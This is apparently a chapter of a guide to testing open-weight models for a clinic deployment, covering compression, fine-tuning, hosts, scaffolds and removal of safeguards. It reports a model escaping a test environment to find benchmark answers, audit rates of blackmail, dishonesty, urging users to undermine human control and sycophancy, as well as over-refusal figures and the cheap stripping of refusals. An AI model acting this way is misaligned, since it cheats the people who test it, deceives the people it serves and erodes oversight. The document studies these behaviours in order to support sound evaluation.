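Outside results also tend to arrive late. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after the model's release, and the British post on K3.1 Pro came out about five weeks after the weights. The K3 assessment came before the weights, but the testers could run only a small selection of tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. A deployer can wait a month for such a report before choosing a model, but a government can't get the weights back if the report is alarming.

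Developers can narrow this gap by delaying the release of a model's weights. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI also published the model's scores on two public hacking benchmarks. That is more than it did for GLM-5.2, although the scores measure capability, not refusals.

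### Checking a test that nobody can read

Secrecy keeps test items out of training data and away from attackers. It also makes the answers harder for a model to look up. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 once escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online.

Errors are harder to find in private tests. CAISI's report of 8 July gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment two weeks later gave the same model 24%. A difference that large probably comes from a change in the set-up. Because ExploitBench is public, anyone can run it to look for the cause. If the same thing happened with CAISI's private hijacking test, only CAISI could investigate, and outsiders might never learn of the discrepancy.

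Testers can make a secret test more trustworthy without publishing the items, for example by committing to its contents in advance. Outsiders currently have to take CAISI's word that it has done this. A tester could prove it by publishing a hash of its items, rubrics and list of benchmarks before the test. When it later retired and published the items, anyone could check them against the hash to confirm that nobody had swapped the questions after seeing the answers, though this would not show that the questions were good.

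Publishing the method helps more. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives the number and type of cyber requests, the number of jailbreaks, the settings and the state of the safeguards. Those details were enough to show how little a 30-item set can establish. The report omits the names of the judge models used in its refusal tests, how often people agreed with them, and the size of the biology set. The missing judge details are a more serious gap than the missing set size, because judges vary so much in what they classify as harmful.

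CAISI also reran two public benchmarks on GLM-5.2 and got the results that Z.AI had reported. This shows that CAISI had set the model up properly. A different host or setting can change the scores. On maths questions, for instance, leaving out the answer format that Z.AI recommends lowered GLM-5.2's scores by 5% to 10%. If a tester can reproduce a known result, its private results from the same set-up deserve more trust, though they can still be wrong if the private test has bad questions or careless grading.

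The best check on a private test is a separate test of the same property, built by someone else. CAISI and the British institute both matched GLM-5.2's hacking skills to those of Opus 4.6 using largely different tasks, so a flaw in one set of questions can't easily explain the agreement. Separate testing also helps address the reasonable suspicion that CAISI, an American agency, is biased against the Chinese competitors it reports on. CAISI found V4 Pro eight months behind, while the British institute put it five months behind on short hacking tasks and more than seven behind on its simulated network. The British figures cover only hacking, but they are much closer to CAISI's estimate than to DeepSeek's. The two institutes work together, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected testers.

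Moonshot's filtering result has none of this support. The company chose and ran the test, has not published the items, and holds the only copy of the unfiltered model. It could let an outside tester run the filtered and unfiltered models on a separate exploit benchmark and publish the difference. Until then, a deployer should treat the 9.5-point reduction as a plausible claim from a company with an interest in the result.

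### NIST's blind tests

NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme might one day hold a shared test for a group of clinics. Outside experts supply the data and the task, developers submit models, and NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral third party.

Under this arrangement, developers can't choose which benchmarks to report. NIST plans to publish each model's name with the dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty. By contrast, in the July comparison of Kimi K3 with American models, the testers did not name the American models. Outsiders still couldn't inspect the test items, so they would have to trust NIST and the data provider about the items' quality.

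AITE can't yet help anyone judge safety. It launched in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model, and NIST's *FAQs* list the tests' subjects as quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests but has not set dates for the later phases. Submitting a model is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to submit. NIST also warns against assuming that a model will perform similarly on new data and tasks.

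## How the deployed version differs from the tested one

The clinic's assistant differs from every model that outsiders have tested. Its weights are compressed and fine-tuned, and the software around it adds instructions, a filter, patient records and tools. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these changes separately, mostly on small models, and found that the same change can make one model safer and another less safe.

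### Compression to 4 bits

Software compresses a model from 16 bits per weight to 4 by rounding each weight to one of sixteen values. Each rounding error is tiny, but there are billions of them. Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its reply, so a small change there can turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their compressed 4-bit copies. In one test, software wrote the first eight tokens (words or parts of words) of a compliant reply to a harmful request, and the model continued it. In the other, the models were given 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply themselves. The table shows how much compression changed the share of harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

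| Test | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| Reply already started | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 point changes were statistically significant. Llama complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The drop is not clearly an improvement, because the 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks. For Qwen2.5-3B, the increase was 19.4 points when a person labelled the replies, though the interval is wide, from 6.0 to 33.4.

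To find the cause, Kaya replaced the real rounding errors with random ones of the same size. The random errors moved the results by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. The changes in the table therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding, so two 4-bit files of the same model can behave differently. Q4_K_M, a llama.cpp format, did not noticeably change Qwen2.5-3B or Llama.

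Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, also found large differences between formats. Across six models, no Q4_K_M copy's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points, though Kadadekar still rejected one of the six copies. With two other common methods, AWQ and GPTQ, refusals fell by 12 to 68 points in 7 of 11 copies, while a measure of text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. If the clinic checked only that its compressed assistant still wrote good replies, it would miss a loss like this.

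Q4_K_M would be a sensible first choice for the clinic, although it uses about 5 bits per weight in practice, so the file would be about 15 gigabytes instead of 12. The clinic would still have to test the quantized model, because the largest models in Kadadekar's study had about 7 billion parameters and one with 24 billion may respond differently to quantization.

Compression can also change over-refusal. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), models refused an average of 18.6% of harmless prompts before compression and 19.1% after compression to 4 bits. Some individual models changed much more. The rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in one small Qwen model and fell by 15.2 in another.

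The type of test matters too. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that Qwen3-4B went along with 43% of deceptive requests at full precision and 54% when compressed to 4 bits, but its score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, barely changed. In a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, measured compliance with harmful requests rose from 57% to 78%, but 42% of the compressed model's answers were repetitive nonsense, some of which the judge may have counted as compliance.

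The software that runs a model can also compress its working memory of the conversation, known as the KV cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3% of harmful prompts without compression, 65.0% with a 4-bit cache and 34.7% with a 2-bit cache. For Mistral 7B, a 4-bit cache lowered the refusal rate by only about 2 points, but the model complied with a fifth of the prompts it had previously refused, so it must have begun refusing others it had answered before. Cache compression is a server setting, so checking the hash of the weight files would not reveal it.

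### Chat template and system instructions

A chat template is the layout that marks which text came from the deployer, the user and the model. Developers train a model with one layout, so software that uses another gives it unfamiliar input. The template can also add text. Llama's includes a date, which Kaya had to hold constant so that runs would be comparable. Kaya used each model's own template throughout, so the study doesn't show how the wrong template would affect safety.

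Some software also writes the opening words of each reply, much as Kaya did in the first test. A greeting pushes the model towards compliance much less than the start of a harmful answer does, but the clinic should include any fixed opening in its tests.

The evidence on instructions is better. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) had six large models answer questions through a chain of four model calls, and varied only how strongly the instructions told the model to look for a problem. Strong instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy on BBQ, the stereotype test, by 2.3 to 22.0 points in all six models compared with asking directly. Strong instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six, by 0.4 to 18.7 points. A four-call chain with minimal instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points, so the wording mattered more than the number of calls.

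Most of the lost accuracy on BBQ came from questions whose passage contained the answer. On those questions, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. Similarly, an instruction meant to make the clinic's assistant careful, such as "never guess at a diagnosis", could stop it from telling a patient with a swollen calf to get care that day.

A model's answers may also depend on who seems to be asking. Gringras cites IatroBench, an earlier benchmark by the same author, in which five models gave less information about a clinical case when a patient seemed to be asking than when a doctor did. The clinic's instructions identify the assistant's users as patients, so a score on questions written for doctors may overstate how much the assistant will tell patients.

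### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the example replies more likely. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews research on why this can weaken refusals even when every example is harmless. Safety training mainly affects the first words of an answer and depends on a small share of the parameters, so further training can easily disturb its effects. The clinic's nurses rarely refuse a patient's request, so nearly all of the clinic's several thousand examples teach the model to start its answers by helping.

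*The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* is the study closest to the clinic's case. It trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs of real booking-support messages, then sent them harmful requests. The average share of strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits, and the drop was largest when the training messages contained personal information. The clinic already has privacy reasons to remove patients' details before training, and doing so may also limit the loss of refusals.

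Results for published medical models are more mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. The medical models' violation rate was 3.4 points lower on average, but a difference that size could easily be chance (p = 0.451), and only 7 of the 14 had lower rates. The UltraMedical models and the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's MedGemma did better than their counterparts, while Meditron3 and the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma did worse.

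Fine-tuning can also improve a model's results on one safety test and worsen them on another. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) found this often among 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. Running one safety benchmark before and after fine-tuning is therefore not enough to show that safety has not declined.

Better performance at the intended task doesn't show that a fine-tuned model is still safe either. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), researchers trained a multilingual model to summarise news stories in one sentence. Its summaries improved by 8.2 points on a standard measure, but its rate of unsafe answers in Korean rose by 4.5 points. Fine-tuning on a different dataset raised the Korean rate by 14.1 points, while random changes of the same size to the weights had no detectable effect. As with compression, the effect depended on the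 pattern of the changes, not only their size. This is also a reason for the clinic to test its fine-tuned model separately in Spanish.

*SafeTune* (2026) describes a set of tools for measuring and repairing such losses, and argues that whoever fine-tuned the model is best placed to do both. It leaves open whether a repair survives further fine-tuning, so the clinic should test again after each round. The clinic has to watch for accidental losses, although someone who removes a model's safeguards on purpose can do far more damage.

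### Hosts and their filters

A company that hosts an open-weight model chooses the precision, the serving software and the default settings. It may also filter requests before they reach the model. Two hosts can therefore offer a model under the same name but return different answers.

*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b on a maths test 32 times with each host. The median score was 93.3% at six of the hosts, 80.0% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells highly compressed models. Azure had been running old software that ignored the setting for how much the model should reason. After Azure fixed this, its score rose to 93.3%.

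*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared two ways of running Kimi K3 on safety tests. In the first, Moonshot hosted the model with reasoning on and a filter in place. In the second, another company, Together, hosted the official weights with reasoning off and no filter.

| Test | Moonshot's host | Together's host |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmails someone in a scenario that offers the chance | 4% | 22–26% |
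| Honesty when there is an incentive to lie (1 is best) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Tries to persuade a user to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |
| Refuses harmless prompts that sound harmful | 70% | 4% |
| Refuses harmful prompts | 98% | 86.5% |

The host, the reasoning setting and the filter all changed at once, so the audit can't show which of them caused most of these differences. The refusal results are the easiest to explain, because most of the harmless prompts sent through Moonshot came back with an empty reply, which suggests that the filter blocked them, not the model. A deployer who saw only Moonshot's results might reject Kimi K3 as overcautious, even though the downloaded weights seldom refuse a harmless prompt.

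This audit has one author and needs checking. Its appendix and main text give different refusal figures, and Moonshot had not yet replied when the audit came out. The blackmail result comes from 100 runs per scenario, without tools. Agarwal has published the logs, so others can check the work. The audit is good evidence that Kimi K3's results depend on how people run the model, but the exact figures are less certain.

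Hosts can also serve the wrong model. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because a service used Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Testers can avoid these problems by running open weights themselves, as CAISI and the clinic do.

The clinic has its own filter, however, and has to test it together with the model. Suppose patients send 200 emergency messages a month, the filter passes 95% of them to a nurse, and the assistant on its own would mishandle 2% of emergencies. If the filter's misses and the assistant's mistakes are unrelated, about 0.2 emergencies a month will be mishandled. But both may fail on the same vaguely worded messages. If the filter's ten misses include all four messages that the assistant would mishandle, all four will be mishandled despite the filter. Separate tests of the filter and the assistant can't distinguish these cases.

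### Scaffolds

A scaffold is software that calls a model several times to complete one task, for example by splitting up the work or having the model check its own answer. The main experiment in Gringras measured how three common scaffolds affect safety scores. It used six models: Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2. Each model answered the same questions directly and through three scaffolds:

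- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, for up to five rounds;
- a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, which the first may then revise once;
- map-reduce, in which the model splits the task into smaller questions, answers each one separately and then combines the answers.

The questions came from four benchmarks: BBQ, TruthfulQA, a set of opinion questions that test for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes), and a mix of XSTest and OR-Bench that tests whether models refuse the right requests. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

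Across all four benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% for map-reduce. The 7.3-point drop for map-reduce means about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The other two scaffolds changed the average by less than a point, but there were larger changes on individual benchmarks, which the next table shows in percentage points.

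| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.21 | −7.55 | −8.31 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.63 | +4.13 | −19.35 |
| Sycophancy | +0.28 | +2.06 | +0.24 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.24 | −0.48 | +6.68 |

The near-zero average effect of map-reduce on sycophancy would mislead a deployer of either Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4, because the two models changed in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion 49.0% of the time when asked directly and 32.2% of the time under map-reduce, a drop of 16.8 points. Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, a gain of 18.8 points.

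One possible explanation is that map-reduce sometimes copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the smaller questions. Models agreed with the user 74.6% of the time when this happened and 60.3% when it didn't. It happened for half of Opus's questions and a quarter of Llama's. The explanation is incomplete, because DeepSeek copied these details most often and lost only 4.2 points.

Much of the loss under map-reduce may come from the tests themselves. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and the smaller questions seldom included the answer options. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, but Llama 4 recovered none. The clinic's patients don't send multiple-choice questions, so its assistant couldn't lose answer options, but it could lose other details, such as the line about a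 swollen calf in a long message about parking.

### Answer format and the reliability of an overall score

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five of the models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Safety scores were higher in the open-ended form, by 4.8 points on BBQ, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 19.6 on sycophancy. The model most resistant to sycophancy was GPT-5.2 in multiple choice (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus) but Opus in open-ended answers (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

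Differences in scoring could account for part of these gaps, because software scored the multiple-choice answers by reading off a letter, while a judge model scored the open-ended ones. The gaps therefore don't show that models behave more safely when they write freely. The open-ended results are more relevant to the clinic because its patients ask questions in their own words.

Gringras also estimated how reliable a model's overall safety score would be if someone chose different benchmarks and scaffolds. The measure is called a generalizability coefficient:

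reliability = variance from stable differences between models / (that variance + variance from the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds)

The estimate was 0.251. A value of 1 would mean that the models' scores relative to one another would stay the same with any similar set of tests, and 0 would mean that the differences between their overall scores came entirely from the tests chosen. The stable differences between models had a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, while the choice of tests and scaffolds added an error of about 4.5 points.

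The 95% interval around the 0.251 estimate runs from 0 to 0.879, or from useless to very good, mainly because the calculation used only five models. Gringras left out Gemini because its sycophancy results were missing. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, again with a very wide interval. These results don't justify approving a deployment on the assumption that this overall safety score is reliable, though they also don't prove that such scores are unreliable.

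The results may not carry over to the clinic's model. Three of the six models were closed, and Gringras used all six through online services. The open-weight models all had at least 70 billion parameters, and none was fine-tuned for a particular field. Gringras also built the testing software mostly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus, the map-reduce loss was still 5.6 points, down from 7.3.

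### Retrieved documents and tools

When the clinic's assistant opens a patient's record, the software places the record's text in the same input as the clinic's instructions and the patient's message. The model has to distinguish instructions from information. Malicious text in a document can therefore hijack the model, but an ordinary document can also mislead it. For example, if an old note describes a calf strain, the assistant might attribute new swelling to the strain.

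Gringras left retrieval out because harmful text in a document would be hard to tell apart from a fault in the model's reasoning. CAISI's hijacking tests on GLM-5.2 cover deliberate attacks but not documents that mislead by accident. The clinic can measure the effect of such documents by sending its 300 emergency messages three times: with no record, with an ordinary record, and with a record containing an old note that suggests a harmless cause. If failures rise only in the third case, the assistant gives old notes too much weight.

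When a model uses a tool, it writes a command in a set format and software carries it out, so a mistake can cancel a real appointment. Developers train models on particular command formats, and Willison notes that small errors in how a host handles these formats can cause unpredictable faults that are hard to diagnose. OpenAI has published a compatibility test for gpt-oss that checks whether a host handles tools correctly, but it doesn't check whether the model uses them safely.

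The small average effect of ReAct in Gringras's study is little reassurance here, because its three tools (a calculator, a notepad and a search of the question's own text) couldn't change anything outside the conversation. The model also used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs with records of tool use. Gringras cites Vijayvargiya and colleagues, who tested agents in more realistic settings and found unsafe behaviour in 51% to 73% of the scenarios where safety was at stake. The rate for routine bookings should be much lower, because those scenarios gave the agents an opportunity to do harm.

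### When to test again

The clinic should keep the version it last tested in full and compare each new version with it on the same messages. How much it needs to rerun depends on what has changed:

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| New base model, another round of fine-tuning, or newly compressed weights | The whole test, in English and Spanish |
| New serving software, host, chat template, reasoning setting or cache setting | 100 fixed messages, then the whole test if the replies differ |
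| New system instructions or an added review step | Emergencies, harmless look-alikes and attacks |
| New or changed filter | Emergencies and look-alikes, with the filter on and off |
| New tool or source of documents | Attacks, and messages that need the tool or documents |
| New language, patient group or purpose | New messages from those patients, and the whole test |

Compressing the weights again after fine-tuning belongs in the first row, even if the clinic uses the same program and settings, because fine-tuning changes the weights and so the rounding errors will be different. When the clinic changes the instructions and the scaffold together, it should test the combination, as Gringras recommends. It should also check the logs to confirm that its safety instructions reach every call to the model.

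The 100 fixed messages are an easy way to catch unannounced changes, such as an automatic software update. When Kaya turned off random word choice and ran 100 prompts twice on the same weights, two of the models gave identical replies every time. The clinic could run its messages this way every night and investigate if any reply changed. This won't work on every server, because some give varying answers even with random word choice turned off.

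A model's replies can change without its safety changing. Kaya also tested 8-bit copies, which are much closer to the originals. Most of their replies to harmful requests differed in wording, and the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly. The clinic could make an 8-bit copy of its own model to see how many verdicts change when the model has barely changed.

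That variation can also keep a retest from detecting a small loss of safety. If 10% of verdicts change on a 600-prompt refusal test, two equally safe versions could differ by as much as 2.5 points by chance. A software update that lowered the refusal rate by half a point would probably go unnoticed. Five such updates could lower it by 2.5 points without any of them failing a comparison with the version before it. The clinic should therefore compare each new version with the last one it tested in full.

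## Testing a model with its safeguards removed

The clinic's own changes can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Other people with a copy of the weights can remove the refusals deliberately, and the thousands of uncensored variants on Hugging Face show that many do. A refusal score measures whether a model will answer, not how useful its answer would be, so it gives little information about what the model can do once its refusals are removed.

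*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did on a test that asks for long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do better at biology scored above 20%, the company's approximate baseline for human experts.

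Evaluators who want to know what an attacker could get from the weights therefore test a stripped model, a copy without its trained refusals.

### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a guarded model and the same model once stripped. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, would have liked to measure it with realistic dangerous questions and expert answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could help attackers, so they combined two easier measurements:

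effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

safety gap = stripped model's result − guarded model's result

The compliance rate is the share of harmful questions about biological, chemical and computer attacks that the model answers, according to a judge model. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that test related knowledge but are harmless. The researchers scored whichever of A, B, C or D the model gave the highest probability, so refusals couldn't lower its accuracy.

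The researchers tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. The Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the biology questions when their safeguards were in place, and with up to 95% after the researchers removed them. Accuracy was about 55% for the smallest Llama model and 85% for the largest. It hardly changed when the safeguards were removed, so safety training had suppressed the answers but left the knowledge in place.

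Suppose both of those models complied with 5% of questions with their safeguards in place and 95% with them removed. The results with safeguards would be about 0.03 and 0.04, so testing the models only in that state would show almost no difference between them. The safety gaps would be about 0.50 and 0.77. In the real results, the gap also widened with model size in both families.

The trend is more reliable than the exact figures. Guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right, so a stripped model that knew nothing would still score about 0.25 if it always complied. Correcting for guessing lowers accuracy to 40% for the smallest Llama and 80% for the largest, and the gap in the example would then double between them instead of growing by about half. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones, in which case their measure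 overstates the danger.

Removing safeguards can also damage a model. One type of method lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though by less in larger models, while another type hardly changed it. This damage did not show up in the multiple-choice scores.

### Results for newer models

Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for the leading open-weight models of 2026. Most later results measure only compliance. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that Yong and colleagues spent about $500 to cut Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on HarmBench from 100% to 5%. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a 2026 pilot in which the group Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models requests for help with terrorism. The two models whose safeguards had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.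 Neither result shows how useful the models' answers were.

Some current models have few refusals to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks that SaferAI set, so removing its safeguards would probably change its results on those tasks very little. Its safety gap there would be close to zero, but that would not show that the model is safe. The next table uses invented scores to show why a safety gap should be reported alongside the model's score without safeguards.

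| Model | Guarded | Stripped | Gap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.76 | Refusals hide a capable model |
| B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.02 | The model is capable and seldom refuses |
| C | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | The model knows little, or the tester failed to strip it |

Models B and C have almost the same gap, but an attacker would much rather have B.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

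Casper and colleagues wrote in a March 2026 review that they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing a maliciously fine-tuned copy before release. OpenAI imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. It then trained copies of gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests and to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

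The company wanted to know whether any copy reached the level it calls "High". In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues compared the biology copy with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below High. The copy scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3.

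The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Without hints, no model completed any of the simulated network attacks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

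A worst-case test can still underestimate what attackers could do with a model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple tools. The released weights won't change, but attackers' tools and training data will improve, so OpenAI's 2025 result could understate what someone can do with gpt-oss today.

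### Apertus 1.5

Apertus is a family of models from Swiss public research institutions, which publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*, describe the release of version 1.5, in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. They reasoned that anyone could train the models to stop refusing harmful requests, so they had to judge how much harm the models could help people do without refusals. They made a version of every release candidate with the refusals removed, tested it by hand and gave outside evaluators access. A bad enough result could block the release.

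| | gpt-oss | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How testers changed the model | Removed refusals and trained it to be more capable | Removed refusals |
| Assumed attacker | A well-funded team of experts | For weapons, a moderately skilled person working at home |
| Outside evaluators | SecureBio, working with OpenAI | A security company, a military cyber centre and Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory |
| Points of comparison | o3 and leading open-weight models | Web searches and similar open-weight models |
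| Published results | Scores, most with error margins | Written conclusions, with a fuller report on request |

The stripped Apertus models wrote realistic-looking instructions for weapons, but the instructions examined were not enough to build one at home and added nothing to what was already on the web. The security company, Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, found the models of limited use for hacking and much less useful than other common open-weight models. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main protection against malicious use is the models' limited capability, not their safety training. Consistent with this, the released 8-billion-parameter model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests on HarmBench but 31.5% of those that used human-written jailbreaks.

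The weapons result is headed "Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and Explosive", but the team excluded the making of biological and nuclear weapons from its threat model because an attacker at home would lack the equipment or materials. This is a reasonable choice for a mid-sized model, but the result provides little evidence about what a well-equipped group could do. Xu and colleagues also withheld the test criteria, which could help attackers, and didn't report how many cases they tried.

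OpenAI's tests are better evidence about a determined attacker, because the Apertus tests removed refusals, which shows only what a model can already do. The Apertus tests are stronger on outside access and language coverage, with work in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. The models with safeguards removed refused less often in Serbian, but this did not change the conclusion about weapons.

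### What testers can't yet do

A successful attack on a stripped model proves that the capability exists, but a failed one may only show that the tester did a poor job. Casper and colleagues explain why it is hard to rule this out:

- Small changes in training settings can decide whether an attack works, and trying every combination would cost too much.
- Most research covers fine-tuning, although people can alter weights in many other ways, and a defence that stops one attack can fail against another.
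- Researchers have no agreed measure of an attacker's effort. Some count training steps, while others count computing time or data.
- Hugging Face hosts far too many models for anyone to test each of them this way.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says that it is unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously.

According to Casper and colleagues, developers of tamper-resistant training often report that it withstands thousands of training examples or more, but in other researchers' tests the best methods lasted only several hundred steps. Even if a defence survives thousands of steps, an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat it.

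If a model proves dangerous with its safeguards removed, its developer would like to delete the dangerous skill and publish the rest. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) looked for a way to do this in a finished model that would resist tampering and leave other skills intact. It used harmless facts and coding skills as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and none of the methods it tested met all of these requirements. For now, the developer may have to retrain the model or keep the weights private.

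### Marginal risk

Supporters of a release can reply that even a dangerous model adds little danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. The added danger is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

OpenAI relied partly on this argument. On most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI hadn't given the rival models the same malicious training, so their worst-case scores would probably have been higher, which would make the marginal risk of gpt-oss lower than it appeared. US policy has also taken this approach. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that NIST asks for attention to marginal risk in its second draft of guidance on misuse.

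The argument depends on choosing the right baseline. An attacker can't use a closed model with working filters as freely as one with its safeguards removed, even if the two are equally capable. If the baseline is a web search, someone has to do the search. Tech Against Terrorism compared answers from the 27 models it tested with what a competent person could find online in a similar time. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about explosives or weapons of mass destruction that went further. *Guardrails Under Test* doesn't report how often each model did this, so some of the 15 may have done it only once.

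An open-weight model that is no more capable than its rivals could still increase the risk if it is cheaper, because attackers could make many more attempts. UK AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, V4 Pro cost about $0.28 per task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Opus.

The most serious problem is that every release raises the baseline for the next. If five models in a row each score 4 points above the best one already available, each adds little, but together they add 20 points. The baseline can rise quickly. NIST reports that GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of a simulated 32-step network attack on average, while Kimi K3, published about six weeks later, reached step 17. Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A developer could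 do this by setting a capability limit above which it won't publish weights, whatever its rivals have released.

### When this matters to a deployer

Most of these results bear on whether to release a model's weights, and the weights of the clinic's model are already public. An attacker can download a copy with the safeguards stripped out whether or not the clinic uses the model. If two candidates handle patients' messages equally well, the clinic therefore has little reason to reject one because its stripped version is better at chemistry.

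The results matter more when someone could alter the copy that the deployer runs. An employee or intruder who can write to the clinic's server could replace the assistant with a version that has no safeguards. They would learn little from the model itself, but it would still have access to patients' records and the appointment calendar. The clinic can limit the damage by restricting who can change the weights and checking their hashes every night. It should also make sure the tools themselves block forbidden actions. Staff can test this by directly sending the booking tool the commands it would get from a model that agreed to everything, such as one to cancel another patient's appointment.

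A company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers has a bigger problem, because any customer might remove the refusals, deliberately or by accident. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service. The company should assume that the refusals may be gone, test what the model can do without them, and rely on filters and monitoring that customers can't change. A deployer that publishes its fine-tuned weights is in the same position as any other developer that releases weights. If the fine-tuning added a dangerous skill, the deployer should test a copy with the refusals removed before release.

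Otherwise, a deployer learns more from tests of the model with its safeguards in place. In one Apertus test, the questions assumed that a piece of harmful health advice was correct. The release candidates consistently warned users about the harm, except in Serbian. Safety training also raised the 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on a hard over-refusal test from 3.6% to 81.5%, although some of those prompts deserved a refusal. A clinic that deployed this model would have to deal with unnecessary refusals, while an attacker with the weights could remove them.

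## Combining the signals into a claim about one deployment

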